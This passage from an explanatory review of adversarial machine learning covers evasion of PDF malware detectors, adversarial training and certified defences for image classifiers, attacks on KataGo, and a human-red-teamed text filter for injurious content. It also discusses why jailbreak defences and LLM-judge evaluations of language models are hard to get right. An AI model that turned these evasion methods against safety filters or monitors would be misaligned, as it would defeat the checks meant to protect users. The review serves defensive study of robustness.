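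In a test on 100,000 PDFs from a real network, the better of two versions of PDFrate marked 0.46% of the benign files as uncertain and caught all 273 malicious ones. In one attack that imitated benign files, 84 of 100 malicious files evaded a simple majority vote, but only 7 got a confident verdict of "benign".

In five of the nine types of attack, at most 10 of 100 files got past the weaker version of PDFrate, but 93 did in the worst one. That attack hid a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a benign one. PDFrate didn't decompress that part, so the malicious content couldn't make its trees' votes differ. The better version, trained on a much larger collection, still let through 81.

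The same paper tested which kind of diversity produces useful disagreement. It replaced the trees with 100 support vector machines and attacked them with a method that reliably beat a single support vector machine. When each classifier used a random tenth of the features, the group flagged 99 of 100 attack files in one test and 92 in another. When every classifier used all the features but learned from different training files, the group flagged none. This fits the previous section's condition for open-source review, that extra reviewers help if they look at different things.

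An attacker who knows about the uncertain range can aim below it. The slides by Xu and colleagues show that EvadeML also evades PDFrate when the detector's threshold is lowered, so the defence makes the search longer without stopping it. Smutz and Stavrou had hoped that the irregular boundaries of a large group of trees would make a direct mathematical attack impractical. In the same year, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, published an algorithm that finds the smallest evasive change to an input for such a group, and a faster approximate one. They demonstrated it on images of digits, not on PDFs. Attackers can also use diversity, as Li and Li (2020) did in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* when they combined several search methods and several sets of permitted changes to attack malware detectors.

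### Retraining and conserved features

Another response is adversarial training on EvadeML's variants. In an earlier version of the same talk, Evans (2016) reported that this reduced evasion of the updated Hidost from 100% to 49%, but that the new detector also flagged 77% of benign files. Adding more benign files to the training data brought false positives back to 0% and evasion back to 100%. By February 2017, Evans had a version with 11% evasion and 7% false positives. On the network that Smutz and Stavrou monitored, a 7% false positive rate would mean almost 7,000 false alarms, compared with 273 malicious files.

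Tong and colleagues had more success by alternating attack and retraining for up to ten rounds. They also tried a less demanding method, in which the simulated attacker changes the list of features directly. These changes can be ones that would break real malware, so the detector trains on attacks that could never happen. To prevent this, they identified conserved features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the malware, such as the object that launches a script when the file opens. Only eight of the 6,087 features in the 2013 version of Hidost were conserved. For the last column of the table, the simulated attacker had to leave the conserved features unchanged.

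| Share of 100 seeds for which EvadeML failed | Original detector | Retrained on EvadeML's variants | Retrained on simulated changes | The same, with conserved features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidost, 2013 version | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, updated | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFrate (a version using SVMs) | 2% | 96% | 100% | not applicable |

Training on EvadeML protected detectors very well against EvadeML itself and cost almost no accuracy on ordinary files. Tong and colleagues then tried other attacks, including MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add to the file. MalGAN evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors on every attempt, but never evaded those trained with conserved features. Most of the EvadeML-trained detectors also failed against reverse mimicry, in which the attacker plants malware in a benign PDF.

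The PDFrate results show even more clearly the risk of testing with a single attack. The researchers replaced the detector's counts and measurements with yes-or-no features, such as whether the file contains any fonts. This raised the share of seeds for which EvadeML failed from 2% to 100%, without retraining. A stronger attack that imitated benign files then evaded the modified detector for many seeds.

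Conserved features alone are not enough. A detector that used only Hidost's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML completely, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a setting that flagged 4% of ordinary benign files. An attacker who cannot remove a feature from the malware may also still be able to hide it from the detector. To target conserved features in this way, the researchers wrote important keywords in an alternative notation that PDF readers can interpret but PDFrate's software could not. The version of PDFrate that relied only on conserved features then caught none of the malware, while the version that used all its features, and had kept the conserved ones fixed during training, still caught 98%.

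### Guarantees against defined changes

Chen and colleagues tried to prove that a detector would withstand every attack of a certain kind. They divided the PDF tree into the 42 branches that can hang directly from its root. One of their guarantees is that the detector still classifies a malicious file as malicious no matter what or how much an attacker adds to any one branch. Another covers deletion within any one branch.

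Nobody could test all these variants, since the branch that holds the pages alone allows 2^1,195 combinations of features. The method instead gives each feature a range. A feature that the attacker could add may be anywhere from 0 to 1, while one outside the chosen branch keeps its value. The researchers then calculate how these ranges pass through the neural network and obtain a limit on its worst possible output. If even that output is "malicious", no attack within the rules can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Training minimises the sum

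L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃)),

where f is the detector, L measures its error, x is the original file, y is its correct label, and the maximum is over all permitted variants x̃.

The main model was provably robust on 99.68% of malicious test files against deletion in one branch, 91.86% against insertion in one branch and 85.28% against deletion in two branches. The false positive rate rose from 0.07% to 0.56%. A detector with ordinary adversarial training withstood a standard attack on 84.6% of files when the attacker could insert within one branch, but the researchers couldn't prove it robust on any file. The proof method is conservative, so an attack may not exist for every file, but a better attack might lower the 84.6%.

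The guarantees cover only the permitted changes. An improved EvadeML that could change any number of branches evaded the main model for every seed, although the hardest seed took 475 changed features, compared with 133 for an ordinary neural network. Reverse mimicry succeeded with all 250 files, because it starts from a benign file and the guarantees cover changes to malicious ones. A stricter model, also guaranteed against insertions in all branches at once, stopped 50.8% of the reverse mimicry files and still caught 44% of the EvadeML seeds after three weeks of attacks designed for it. Its false positive rate was 1.89%, which is probably too high for a mail provider that scans millions of harmless attachments.

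### How the permitted changes decide the result

Chen and colleagues also attacked a detector in which adding features to a file can never make it look more benign. EvadeML's usual operators had little success, because the search had to rely on deletion and often deleted the malware itself. The researchers then added an operator that moves the harmful code to another place in the file where it will still run. With this operator, EvadeML evaded the detector for every seed and never had to change more than ten features.

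The detector had not become weaker, so its earlier success had depended on which operators the attacker had. This supports part of the inverted maxim, since a new kind of operator helped the attacker more than a longer search with the old ones. But the defenders also gained a lot from knowing the operators. Once they could describe a kind of change precisely, they could train the detector against it or even prove that it would fail for most files, and the attacker had to find a different kind.

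EvadeML also attacked detectors that did not change during the attack. Xu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could test variants without the detector's owner noticing or responding. Their seed files exploited Acrobat Reader flaws published in 2007 and 2009, and they ran the files on Windows XP. The evasion rates therefore cannot be applied to the commercial malware detectors of 2025 and 2026, whose owners update them and can check both a file's structure and what it does when it runs.

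## Image classifiers: adversarial training against one and several kinds of change

Chen and colleagues trained their PDF detectors to withstand the worst permitted variant of each file. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues had already set out the same idea for images in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The idea suits images better than PDFs because an attacker can alter an image by a tiny amount that is easy to measure.

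### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The developer wants to solve

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

- x is an image, stored as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label.
- D is the distribution that the images and labels come from, and E is the average over it.
- θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
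- δ is the change that the attacker adds to the image, and S is the set of permitted changes.
- L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is.
- ρ(θ) is therefore the average loss when the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the developer solves the outer one by choosing θ to make that worst loss small. If ρ(θ) is close to zero, almost no permitted change makes the network misclassify an image.

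Nobody can try every δ, so Mądry and colleagues search for a bad one with a method called projected gradient descent. One training step looks like this, with the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for a record-setting model:

1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
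2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, its sign shows whether raising or lowering the value would make the network more wrong. Move every value by 2 in the harmful direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, bring it back to 8. A value that began at 100 can go no higher than 108.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 ten times.
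5. Adjust θ to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the correct labels.

The ten rounds of attack make each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

The method depends on the search finding changes close to the worst possible. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but the losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out a rare, much worse change.

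### What the distance bound does

The set S contains every change that moves no colour value by more than ε, here 8 out of 255. This limit is an ℓ∞ bound. An ℓ2 bound instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ1 bound limits the sum of the sizes of the changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot.

Even a tight bound allows an enormous number of variants. The standard test set, CIFAR-10, consists of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and each value can take up to 17 whole-number settings within the bound, so one image has up to 17^3,072 variants, or about 10^3,780.

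The bound makes robustness measurable because a change this small should not change the correct label. A tester can therefore count the altered images that a network misclassifies without having a person check them, whereas Xu and colleagues had to run every mutated PDF to see whether it was still malware. Every defence also faces an attacker with the same powers, so the defences' scores can be compared.

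### Defences that hid the gradient

Testers measure robustness by attacking the model, so a weak attack makes a weak defence look strong. Many early defences looked stronger than they were because they made the gradient useless, often without their designers intending it. Attacks that followed the gradient to find changes that would fool the classifier got stuck, even though such changes still existed.

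Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference that claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or unstable. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, using a different remedy for each cause:

- Some defences passed the image through a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding its colours. The attackers ran the real step forwards, and replaced it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient.
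- Others altered the image at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws.
- A third group ran the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The attackers rewrote the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

In response to failures like these, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites their results on 49 published defences. All but one of the defences were less robust under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported, and for eight the difference was more than 30 percentage points.

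### Fresh attacks and stored ones

Adversarial training generates new attacks at every step, which takes much more computation than generating a large collection once and training on it. New attacks are needed because a stored attack exploits the mistakes of the network it was made against. Once training has corrected those mistakes, the network classifies the stored images easily, although it now has other mistakes. The maximum in the formula is taken at the current θ, so the attack has to change whenever θ does.

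Generating new attacks during training isn't enough if the attacks are weak. One form of training needs less computation because it takes one large step along the gradient instead of ten small ones, but the network can learn to resist that single step without becoming robust to anything else. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, with a bound of 12 out of 255, a network trained this way classified 80.23% of ordinary images correctly and 0.00% of those altered by AutoAttack. The paper's own improved one-step method raised the second figure to 32.13%.

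According to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a leading one-step configuration still collapses in about half of its runs. With the paper's proposed guard, it did not collapse in any of four runs and reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10. The only better method in the comparison used several steps and required several times as much compute.

### Results on CIFAR-10

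RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, starting with AutoAttack. Its newest CIFAR-10 entries date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the model by Bartoldson and colleagues as first in June 2026. These are results for the bound of 8 out of 255:

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
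|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Mądry and colleagues originally reported 46% for CIFAR-10, so years of stronger attacks have lowered their result by only about two points. Four other defences on the list, published in 2019 and 2020, have fallen below 1.5%. This is good evidence that adversarial training gives real robustness within the bound, even though an attacker can still fool the best model on about one image in four.

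AutoAttack can miss attacks that succeed. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to the leading model that suppresses small variations in its internal features, and reported a record accuracy under attack of 75.28%. When testers attacked it using a smooth approximation of that operation, as Athalye and colleagues had done with earlier defences, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the original model.

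Robust models also make more mistakes on images that haven't been attacked. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found the robust models 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average. The leading robust model gets 93.68% right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier of any design, so it makes almost 13 times as many errors.

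The leading model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images plus 300 million synthetic ones, using more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to hundreds of training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much data and computing power a developer used. Getting close to that level with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

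Part of the remaining gap comes from the bound on how much an attack may change an image. The leading model misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 altered images, and three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 examined these errors. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some of these seemed to show an object from the wrong class. Excluding the 727 raises the model's score to 79.49%. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that a change of 8 out of 255 is sometimes large enough to make the original label wrong.

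### Changes outside the bound

A real attacker has no reason to stay within an ℓ∞ bound. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of advertisers who alter their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. The team trained classifiers on one kind of change and tested them on six others: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, distorted JPEG encoding, artificial fog, artificial snow, and a patterned noise. For each kind, an optimiser chose the details, such as the direction and brightness of the snowflakes, to cause the most errors.

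In the scores below, 100 means that the classifier did as well as classifiers trained on the attack being tested. The images came from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Score against ℓ∞ changes | Average score against the six unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, up to 4 out of 255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
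| ℓ∞, up to 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best setting | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together, best setting | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the bound from 4 to 16 made the classifier much better against ℓ∞ changes and worse against everything else. Tests using only ℓ∞ attacks would have shown steady progress. Training on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes took twice as much computing power as training on ℓ2 changes alone and added 0.2 points.

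Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. This seems too harsh, since ℓ2 training more than tripled the score against kinds of change that were absent from training. They also found that AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of attacks and needs less computation than adversarial training, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on ordinary images.

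### Training against several kinds at once

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that in some cases a defender who knows which kinds of change to expect cannot succeed by training on all of them.

Their proof uses a simple artificial task. The label y is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The input has one strong feature, which equals y with high probability, and d weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, one weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all the weak features has a mean of +200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

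An ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 2η = 0.04 can move the average sum of the weak features from +200 to −200, making them point to the wrong label, but can hardly change the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but using the same budget on the weak features would move their sum only from 200 to 198. A classifier can therefore resist the ℓ∞ attacker by using the strong feature, or the ℓ1 attacker by using the weak ones.

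The classifier cannot resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Suppose the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. The input could be an example of class +1 changed by an ℓ∞ attack or one of class −1 changed by an ℓ1 attack, and the classifier cannot tell which. Its error rate averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than if it always gave the same answer.

Tramèr and Boneh point out that real images are much more complicated than this, so the theorem doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable in practice. They measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, pairing ℓ∞ changes with either ℓ1 changes or small rotations and shifts of the image. Their ℓ∞ bound was 4 out of 255, half the leaderboard's bound. To train on both kinds of change, they used whichever attack did more damage to each image.

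| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ℓ∞ only, attacker picks either kind | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Trained on the second kind only, attacker picks either kind | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained on both, attacker picks either kind | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Trained on both, attacker blends the two | 58.0% | 56.0% |
| Highest possible without a trade-off, attacker picks either kind | 66.2% | 71.0% |

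Training on both kinds of change helped a great deal, bringing accuracy within about five points of the best that separate specialist models would allow. Simply combining two specialists, however, may produce a model that resists neither kind. The blended attack uses part of the permitted ℓ∞ change and part of the permitted rotation, so it is no larger overall, yet it lowered the model's accuracy by almost ten points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, blending reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Defending against each kind of change separately therefore doesn't guarantee a defence against their combinations.

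On MNIST, adversarial training also hid gradients unintentionally. Most of a digit's image is black, and models trained with ℓ∞ attacks learned to ignore any pixel below a threshold. A larger change to a few pixels could cross the threshold, but the gradient below it was zero, so gradient-based attacks had no direction to follow. A model trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together therefore seemed robust to all three. Attacks that used only the model's outputs, as later attacks on PDF detectors did, reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

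*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ran a wider test, with 16 defended CIFAR-10 models and 180 attacks, made up of nine kinds of change at 20 strengths each. For each attack, it scored a model's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained on that attack. The highest average score across all the attacks was 67.76%, but the highest score on a model's worst attack was only 3.30%. Against its worst attack, every model did worse than random guessing, which would get one image in ten right. More training data improved the average but made little difference to the worst case. Attacks that moved pixels around were the hardest to resist. No model had been trained on all nine kinds of change.

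Recent work has made modest progress against three known kinds of change, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) trains several specialist sub-networks and chooses among them for each image. It correctly classified 39.65% of images from 100 ImageNet classes when the attacker could use whichever of the three attacks worked, compared with 37.52% for the best earlier method in its comparison. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 73.58%, so the attacker could still overturn nearly half of its correct answers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, accuracy under attack rose from 15.86% to 18.23%. *S2O* (2026) reports the best results so far on CIFAR-10 against the same three kinds, at two sets of bounds.

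Training time is another obstacle, since it grows in proportion to the number of kinds of change in Tramèr and Boneh's method. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that need less computation because they pick one kind at each step, either at random or by favouring the kinds that the model handles worst. When there are many kinds, keeping track of which ones the model handles worst also takes a lot of computation.

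### Guarantees inside a radius

All of these scores depend on the attacks tried. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the exact size in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the noisy copies of the new image largely overlap with those of the old one, so the vote can't change much. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ and that at least a share p of the copies, more than half, vote for the winning class. No change with an ℓ2 length below

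R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can then alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies.

If σ = 0.25, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and p = 90%, the radius is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. At worst, an attack of length 0.16 could reduce the winning class's share from 90% to 74%, and one of length 0.32 could reduce it to 50%, where the class might lose. An attack of length 0.32 could change a single colour value by 82 out of 255, or change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.5 each.

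The leaderboard's attacker can change every value by 8, which corresponds to an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than five times this radius. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but makes the copies harder to recognise. Even a unanimous vote gives only a limited radius, because the classifier can only sample the possible noise. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example.

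RobustBench includes one model whose developers proved its ℓ∞ robustness on 32.24% of test images. The model classifies 32.64% correctly under the best known attack, so a stronger attack could lower that figure by at most 0.4 percentage points. But it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

### Language models have no such bound

After more than a decade of work, researchers still haven't solved the problem of defending classifiers against small changes to small images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models are a harder case because researchers lack the tools that made the limited progress on images possible.

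The first difficulty is defining the attack. For an image classifier, it makes sense to keep the attacker close to the original picture, because replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct answer too. A jailbreak has no original to stay close to. The model should never produce the harmful output, whatever the user types, so every possible text belongs to the set S. Rando and colleagues accept that the image bound was always artificial, and that resisting small changes is necessary for security but not sufficient. The bound did at least let researchers compare defences.

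The inner maximum is also much harder to calculate without a bound. An attacker can raise a colour value by 2 and see the loss rise slightly, but can't increase a word by a small amount. Gradients are therefore a poor guide, and automatic searches often produce gibberish. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people working by hand still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. A developer who can't generate near-worst attacks during training has to rely more on stored attacks that have already succeeded, which have the weakness described above. Certified defences have no obvious equivalent either, because a certified radius means little without a way to measure distance.

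Evaluation is also harder, because deciding whether a long answer is harmful takes more judgement than checking a label. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it can be wrong, and an attack may fool both it and the model under test. A defence that used the same judge as its own filter would automatically get a perfect score, while one that refused every request would be safe but useless. Companies also often change their models without announcing it. These updates protect users from newly published attacks, but they may prevent other researchers from repeating a test on the same system.

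## Go programs retrained after each new attack

The board game Go is a good test of whether a defender can keep up by retraining after each new attack. An attacker can play only legal moves, and the rules determine who has won, so Go avoids two of the problems with testing language models.

### Why Go favours the defender

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

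*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons to expect Go programs to be easier to defend than most AI systems. The best programs play far above human level, so lack of skill is not the obstacle. The attacker can choose from only a limited set of moves each turn. Robust image classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images than standard ones do, but Go has no such built-in trade-off, because resisting an opponent's tricks is part of playing well. The defenders also knew from the start about one attack that novices can easily learn to stop.

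The defended program was KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and the December 2023 version was superhuman with 64 visits per move. The threat model assumes the attacker can run KataGo's network on any position but cannot see its weights. KataGo stays fixed while the attacker trains, and its owner can retrain it between attacks.

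### How a weak player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second Go program, the adversary, on thousands of games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found the cyclic attack:

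1. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo is likely to control.
2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but its network rates the ring as safe, so it plays elsewhere.
5. The adversary fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the whole of it, which usually decides the game.

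KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards one kind of position that KataGo misjudges, where KataGo's skill in other positions doesn't help.

With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97% of its games against the adversary. More search helped only a little, because the search relies on the same network to judge positions. Even with 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help.

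### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began including training games that started from positions based on the cyclic attack. These made up 0.08% of training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games it played against KataGo, even when KataGo used just 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it started winning again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later versions.

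| KataGo version | Extra training for the attacker, in GPU-days | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins with more search | Attacker's total compute as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 2,223 (from scratch) | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

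A GPU-day here is a day's work by one V100, an older AI chip. The last column counts everything that went into each program, including the earlier adversary that the attacker started from and KataGo's ordinary training. (Wang and colleagues put the first figure at 14%, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training.)

Retraining worked very well against attacks KataGo had seen. Wu added positions from the December 2023 attack in February 2024, and by May the attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%. But the next attack succeeded more often, with about a quarter as much extra training. Tseng and colleagues attributed the earlier run's slower progress to its long training schedule and bad luck, so the figures don't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat, but they give little sign that each repair made the next attack require more training. KataGo was still better off than with no defence,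 since none of the later attackers got back to a 97% win rate.

The team also found an attack that didn't use rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. This attacker used 6% of KataGo's compute and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though it did much worse when KataGo searched more. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games.

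### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks that somebody has noticed, so Tseng and colleagues automated the process, starting from the undefended KataGo. In each round, they retrained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then retrained the adversary against the new KataGo.

After nine rounds, KataGo lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the adversary trained against this final version won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary used 26% as much compute as the defender in total, and less than 4% as much in its last round of training.

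This adversary had developed alongside KataGo through every round, which an outside attacker could not have done, so the team trained two more attackers with access only to the final version. At 512 visits they won 81% and 91% of games, using 5% and 9% of the defender's compute. At 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, so the nine rounds gave considerable protection against a new attacker if KataGo searched enough. It is hard to predict how long that protection would last, because the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search.

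Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 it took to train KataGo to resist them. A defender who already has examples of an attack can therefore repair the weakness with relatively little compute, but one who wants to repair it before anyone exploits it must also run the search. The search took so much compute that in several rounds the team stopped it before the adversary had become strong, which gave KataGo less to learn from.

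The final version was slightly weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended KataGo beat it in 66% of games, though both were still far above human level.

### Changing the network's architecture

The cyclic attack works on several other Go programs, nearly all of which probably use convolutional networks. These networks combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. A vision transformer, by contrast, can relate distant parts of the board directly.

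Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based Go program that won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played the program, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78%, even though the program now used 65,536.

The attacker's total compute was 467% of the defender's, mostly because the defending transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days. The attacker already had 2,223 GPU-days of training from the original attack and needed only another 409, or 73% of the defender's total. Tseng and colleagues also cite a program that combines the two kinds of network, which was more robust to cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

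### Did KataGo learn the attacks or the weakness?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences helped KataGo resist particular attacks but did not correct the underlying weakness. In the nine-round experiment, every adversary used a ring, but the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it kept changing. A person who knows how to beat one version of the attack can beat them all by capturing the stones inside. KataGo did not reliably apply what it had learned from one version to the next. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the work, also reports that the robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries.

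A test on the transformer shows how specific its weakness is. In one position on a small 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping a single stone broke the ring and lowered the estimate for White to 1.7%.

This explanation is a little too strong. The nine-round KataGo never trained against the December 2023 attacker, yet it got steadily better at resisting it over the first four rounds, then stopped improving. Training on some rings therefore gave some protection against others. The last adversary of the nine rounds could also beat every earlier version of KataGo, which suggests that it exploited a weakness KataGo had from the start rather than one that retraining had created.

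The cause of the weakness is still uncertain. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely reach a position that both copies misjudge. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that the damage from the gift attack and one of the newcomers' ring attacks comes too many moves later for the network to detect. This is consistent with both attacks succeeding less often when KataGo searches more, but it fits the strongest ring attacks less well, because they still often succeed at 65,536 visits.

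If self-play is the cause, training against a wider range of opponents might help more than further repairs. Tseng and colleagues propose training methods that maintain a population of strategies, as well as more efficient ways of generating attacks. They also suggest updating the defender while the attacker is still searching, which none of their experiments allowed.

### How long people need to break a text filter

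*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes repeated adversarial training on text, with people as the attackers. A language model added one sentence to a story, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. Contractors wrote injurious examples that got past the classifier, and another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased them to make more. The contractors then rewrote further examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each of these three stages.

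| | Before adversarial training | After all three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injurious sentences missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the attackers' work but had no measurable effect on random failures, which had already fallen about 800-fold because the classifier used a very strict threshold. According to Redwood Research, which ran the study, about 2.5% of the original sentences were injurious, compared with 0.003% of those that passed the classifier before any adversarial training. At that threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage to the stories because the language model could write another sentence, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless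 questions would be much less useful.

Finding one of the filter's failures by checking random sentences would have meant labelling about 30,000 of them, at a cost of around $10,000. A contractor with the tool could find one in 13 minutes, for about $8. As with the PDF detectors, good results in ordinary use were weak evidence of resistance to attack.

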